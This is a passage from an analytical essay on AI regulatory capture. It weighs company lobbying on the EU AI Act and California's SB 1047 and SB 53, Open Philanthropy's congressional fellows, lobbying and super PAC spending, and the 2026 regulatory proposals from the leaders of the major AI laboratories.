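In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company that lobbies for a rule and gets it has not necessarily captured the regulator. They note that most people who discuss capture in AI think only of established companies supporting strict rules to keep newcomers out. Their definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules.

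Three signs would point to capture:

- Large companies ask for licences or similar permissions.
- The rules cost small rivals more than they cost large companies.
- Enforcement is weak, or the rules demand little that large companies don't already do.

To blame the statements as well, there would have to be evidence that companies used them to get these results.

### Company positions on the rules

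OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for licences at the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023. According to Gizmodo (2023), OpenAI also published a post arguing that companies should need a licence to work on superintelligence. The extinction statement came out after both proposals, so it could not have prompted them unless Altman had already seen a draft, though it could have made them more persuasive.

OpenAI asked for licensing, the kind of rule that Andreessen and Ng feared, but not all other AI companies agreed. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Blumenthal and Hawley included licences in a legislative framework that September, but Congress did not enact the framework.

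OpenAI had much more success in Europe, where it asked for weaker rules. Documents obtained by Perrigo (2023) for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* show that its staff met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high risk" under the AI Act, which would have imposed strict transparency and human oversight requirements on them. It also opposed an amendment that would have applied the label to systems producing text or images that people could mistake for human work.

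The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 contained neither provision. It instead gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, an approach OpenAI told Perrigo it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that officials had requested its paper and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

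This lobbying began in 2022, so it did not depend on either of the 2023 statements. OpenAI also did not adopt the pause letter's view afterwards. On 31 March 2023, two days after the letter came out, an OpenAI employee told Commission officials that releasing models and adjusting them in use was "of great importance". The letter may still have helped OpenAI by accident. Twelve members of the Parliament cited it when they promised separate rules for foundation models, and OpenAI preferred such rules to the high-risk label.

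California's SB 1047 is a better test of the claim that companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors. CAIS's lobbying arm sponsored the bill, which covered only very expensive models. If the companies had signed the extinction statement to obtain such rules, they should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic had requested, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI would also have had to comply, supported it.

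Company positions on SB 53, the milder law California passed in 2025, fit a weaker version of the capture claim. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with state rules. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 does resemble existing practice, because the leading developers had already published safety frameworks. But its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does little to hold back start-ups.

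Evidence of weak enforcement is easier to find. Testing in the US and Britain is mostly voluntary, and the state laws require no outside audits. This outcome suits the companies, but the pause letter called for the opposite, so it would have been an odd way to pursue it.

### What researchers have found about industry influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. The other pointed out that AI developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, an argument that has since become weaker.

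Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. But in 15 of the 17 interviews, they said that companies influence policy through agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials discuss. Extinction warnings could work this way, but most of the experts' examples were different, and included arguments about competition with China, voluntary company standards and the claim that regulation harms innovation. Some companies had also supported regulation much less in private than in public.

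Companies certainly had access to lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and some alternatives to the industry's preferred approach were presented as unworkable or even anti-American. A study of what people said in hearings cannot establish what changed a senator's mind, and Congress passed no general AI law after the hearings.

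Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 written comments to government agencies on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They looked for "information capture", in which companies gain control over decisions by supplying large amounts of technical material. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture. However, they left out reports attached to the comments, and their citation counts do not cover the dinners and private meetings that Wei's experts described.

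### Whether the warnings were advertising

A product that might end the world sounds powerful, and so perhaps worth buying or investing in. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks, whereas the tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research.

If such warnings were good for sales, more technology companies should have used them, but the heads of the largest ones mostly played the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all been dismissive. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to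 humanity's continued existence. He talked about extinction less as the company grew.

This is fairly good evidence that advertising was not the original motive. It is weaker evidence about the statements' effect, since a sincere warning can also attract customers. But OpenAI had little need for the extra publicity in 2023, because ChatGPT was already famous and Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment in January, before either statement.

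### The congressional fellows

The best-documented case of people worried about extinction influencing Congress involves a foundation rather than a company. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first fellows.

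Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who was proposing licences, had a Horizon fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. American law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of such fellows, and other organisations fund similar fellowships. But Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because fellows could help write laws on subjects where their funder had policy aims.

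Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies:

- It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz, its main donor, had invested in Anthropic.
- One of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.
- Karnofsky, its former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He described the 2017 money as a grant for safety work that gave the foundation no shares, and called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks or send them to particular offices. However, Politico found a document from August 2022 that invited candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's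 interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview.

Levine and his critics also disagreed about which companies licensing would burden. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups, whose systems were less dangerous. The researcher Deborah Raji replied that licensing would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. The answer depends on where the threshold for licensing is set and how fast computing gets cheaper. A high threshold would spare small companies at first, but they would reach it as soon as they tried to catch up.

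Open Philanthropy has policy preferences. In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they often find proposed rules on smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive" and are sceptical of rules that do little about the worst risks. A critic who fears agenda capture, in which one group's concerns crowd out others, could reasonably quote that passage. But they also pointed out that the organisation had funded research groups with conflicting findings on whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

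The influence network existed before the statements. Horizon's first fellows had their funding in 2022, and by 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, had sent a separate licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for work on AI risks, and said that funders had no influence on its recommendations. (Wei, lead author of the interview study on capture, was also a RAND fellow.) Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several other well-funded groups had appeared that year, most with links to effective altruism.

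Open Philanthropy had funded CAIS, and Moskovitz signed the extinction statement, so the statement and the fellowships both resulted from the same giving. The fellows gave people with these concerns a regular presence in the offices drafting AI bills, which a one-sentence statement could not do. But neither the statement nor the fellowships led to the licensing law that critics feared.

### Who reacted, and to what

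The pause letter provoked opposition directly. On 7 April 2023, nine days after it came out, Ng and LeCun held an online discussion called "Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea". It is less clear whether the extinction statement also provoked opposition. Andreessen published his essay a week after the statement, and Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*, reported that Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He may have been referring to the statement, or to Altman's testimony three weeks before the essay.

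One group of opponents had organised before either text appeared. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, began in 2022. Andreessen gave similar ideas a much larger audience with a manifesto in October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) noted that the manifesto listed existential risk, sustainability and socially responsible investing among its enemy ideas. Andreessen blamed a campaign against technology that had supposedly lasted sixty years, so the events of that spring are unlikely to explain all of his anger.

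| Date | Opponent | Target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Ng and LeCun | The six-month pause |
| October 2023 | Andreessen | Existential risk, sustainability and other ideas |
| December 2023 | Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner | Politicians who favour "misguided" regulation |
| May 2024 | Two partners at Andreessen Horowitz | Large companies' seats on a government AI safety board |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | "Hand-wringing about safety" |
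| October 2025 | David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser | Anthropic and state AI laws |

Only the first of these targets is specific to one of the statements, and the later ones are mostly companies, officials and rules. Axios (2024) quoted the Andreessen Horowitz partners saying that large companies were "vying to control nascent technologies through regulation". This is the bootlegger argument without any mention of extinction.

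Vance brought that argument into government. At the Paris summit in February 2025 he said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", referring to Sunak's Bletchley summit. He also warned that large companies asking for safety rules might be seeking their own advantage, a suspicion he had voiced as a senator in 2024. The extinction statement may have played some part in Sunak's turn towards safety, and so in the reaction against his summit, but both links are uncertain.

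Sacks wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay by Clark about being afraid of what AI might become, and he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Amodei's 2023 signature was consistent with Sacks's accusation, but Clark's essay and the new law gave Sacks more immediate reasons to complain.

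### Money, elections and state laws

Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 3,410 lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023, 120% more than in 2022. Industry hired about 85% of them. The count includes each person once per client, and covers 2,136 individuals. The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose to 460 and then stayed almost level in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Lawmakers and lobbyists said the lobbying helped stall AI bills. Spending reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

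The increase in 2023 is weak evidence of a backlash against the statements, and the growth in AI news coverage is equally weak evidence of their success. ChatGPT had made AI valuable, and governments were drafting rules for it. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying for a lighter AI Act before the statements appeared. Berger and Oehlsen, who had good reason to notice a backlash against the warnings, say AI's growing economic importance led to the "well-financed opposition" to AI safety work.

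In December 2023 Horowitz announced that his investment firm would support candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not. An expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this to mean that the firm opposed any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wiener introduced SB 1047 the following February, so the announcement was not a response to that bill.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Sludge (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future claimed to have $125 million, a large part of it from Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta has funded committees of its own. Anthropic took the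 other side and gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

These committees make it hard to argue that the industry has a single strategy. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, but its president paid for a campaign against the author of a safety law. Anthropic's money went to candidates who favoured such laws. Commercial interest explains much of this spending, since a law that delays a large developer by even a few months could cost it far more than $125 million.

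The same companies and investors wanted federal law to override state rules, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would hold the industry back. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, was mainly concerned about children and musicians. Supporters later failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and in December Trump issued an executive order calling for a task force to challenge state laws in court.

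The vote suggests that concern about present harms protected state regulation better than fear of extinction could have. The ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws on catastrophic risk, along with many of their rules on deepfakes and chatbots, which had much broader support. Since most of the affected laws did not concern catastrophic risk, the attempted ban seems unlikely to have been mainly a reaction to the statements.

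### The change of administration

Trump's return to office caused the sharpest break in American AI policy, and his party had promised part of it. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans pledged to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas". The second complaint applies more to the order's provisions on bias and civil rights than to its reporting rules for powerful models.

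However, the retreat in Washington had started before the election. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, had signed the extinction statement and once said he was "freaked out" by AI. By spring 2024 he was co-chairing the House task force on AI and wanted to know exactly what threat a law on advanced models would prevent. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, called licensing the wrong path and said that colleagues had become more realistic. He had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, including Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Four months before Trump took office, California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying.

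Lieu's case comes closest to showing that the statement was a weak basis for legislation. By signing it, he endorsed a priority but no policy, and he later asked what the specific threat was, which the statement had left out. He did not say that the warning itself had put him off. Lobbying explains the 2024 retreat better than resentment of the statements does, and the change of administration explains most of what followed in 2025.

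### Whether the backlash lasted

By summer 2026, opponents of AI safety rules still had money and allies but no longer controlled what the government did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the administration still publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach could not continue. Fears about cyberattacks had led them to intervene twice in model releases, first with Anthropic and then with OpenAI.

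Employees of AI companies had changed their position too. No one at OpenAI had signed the pause letter in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped to shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A request for a means of slowing down later is much easier for an employee to sign than a call for an immediate halt.

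The heads of the three laboratories also published proposals for regulation that summer, and the capture argument came back with them. Each one uses an existing body as a model:

- Amodei proposed a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block a model's release from the first day.
- Hassabis proposed a standards body like FINRA, which American brokers fund and the government oversees. Its reviews would be voluntary at first.
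- Altman proposed an international forum led by the US, modelled on the nuclear watchdog IAEA, which would certify countries and companies.

Large companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, as Axios pointed out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Hassabis's design carries the most obvious risk of capture, because the companies would pay for the body that judges their models. Amodei's is stricter and closer to the three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by December. A blocking power burdens the company asking for it, but a small rival might find a long review harder to survive.

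Other companies instead favoured wider access to AI. Zuckerberg argued that giving many people access to powerful AI would protect them from control by a few companies and governments. Huang organised a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download, and Axios reported that he persuaded Google and OpenAI, among others, to sign. Their support is weak evidence against Ng's claim that large companies want to suppress open models, because they gave up almost nothing by signing.

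Amodei's proposals are the hardest to classify as either safety measures or self-interest. Besides compulsory testing, he wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Chips and distillation both help Chinese developers produce powerful open-weight models, and one such model, Kimi K3, had just reached the level of the leading American systems. Restrictions would make it harder for dangerous abilities to spread beyond anyone's control, but would also protect Anthropic from a competitor that gives its models away.
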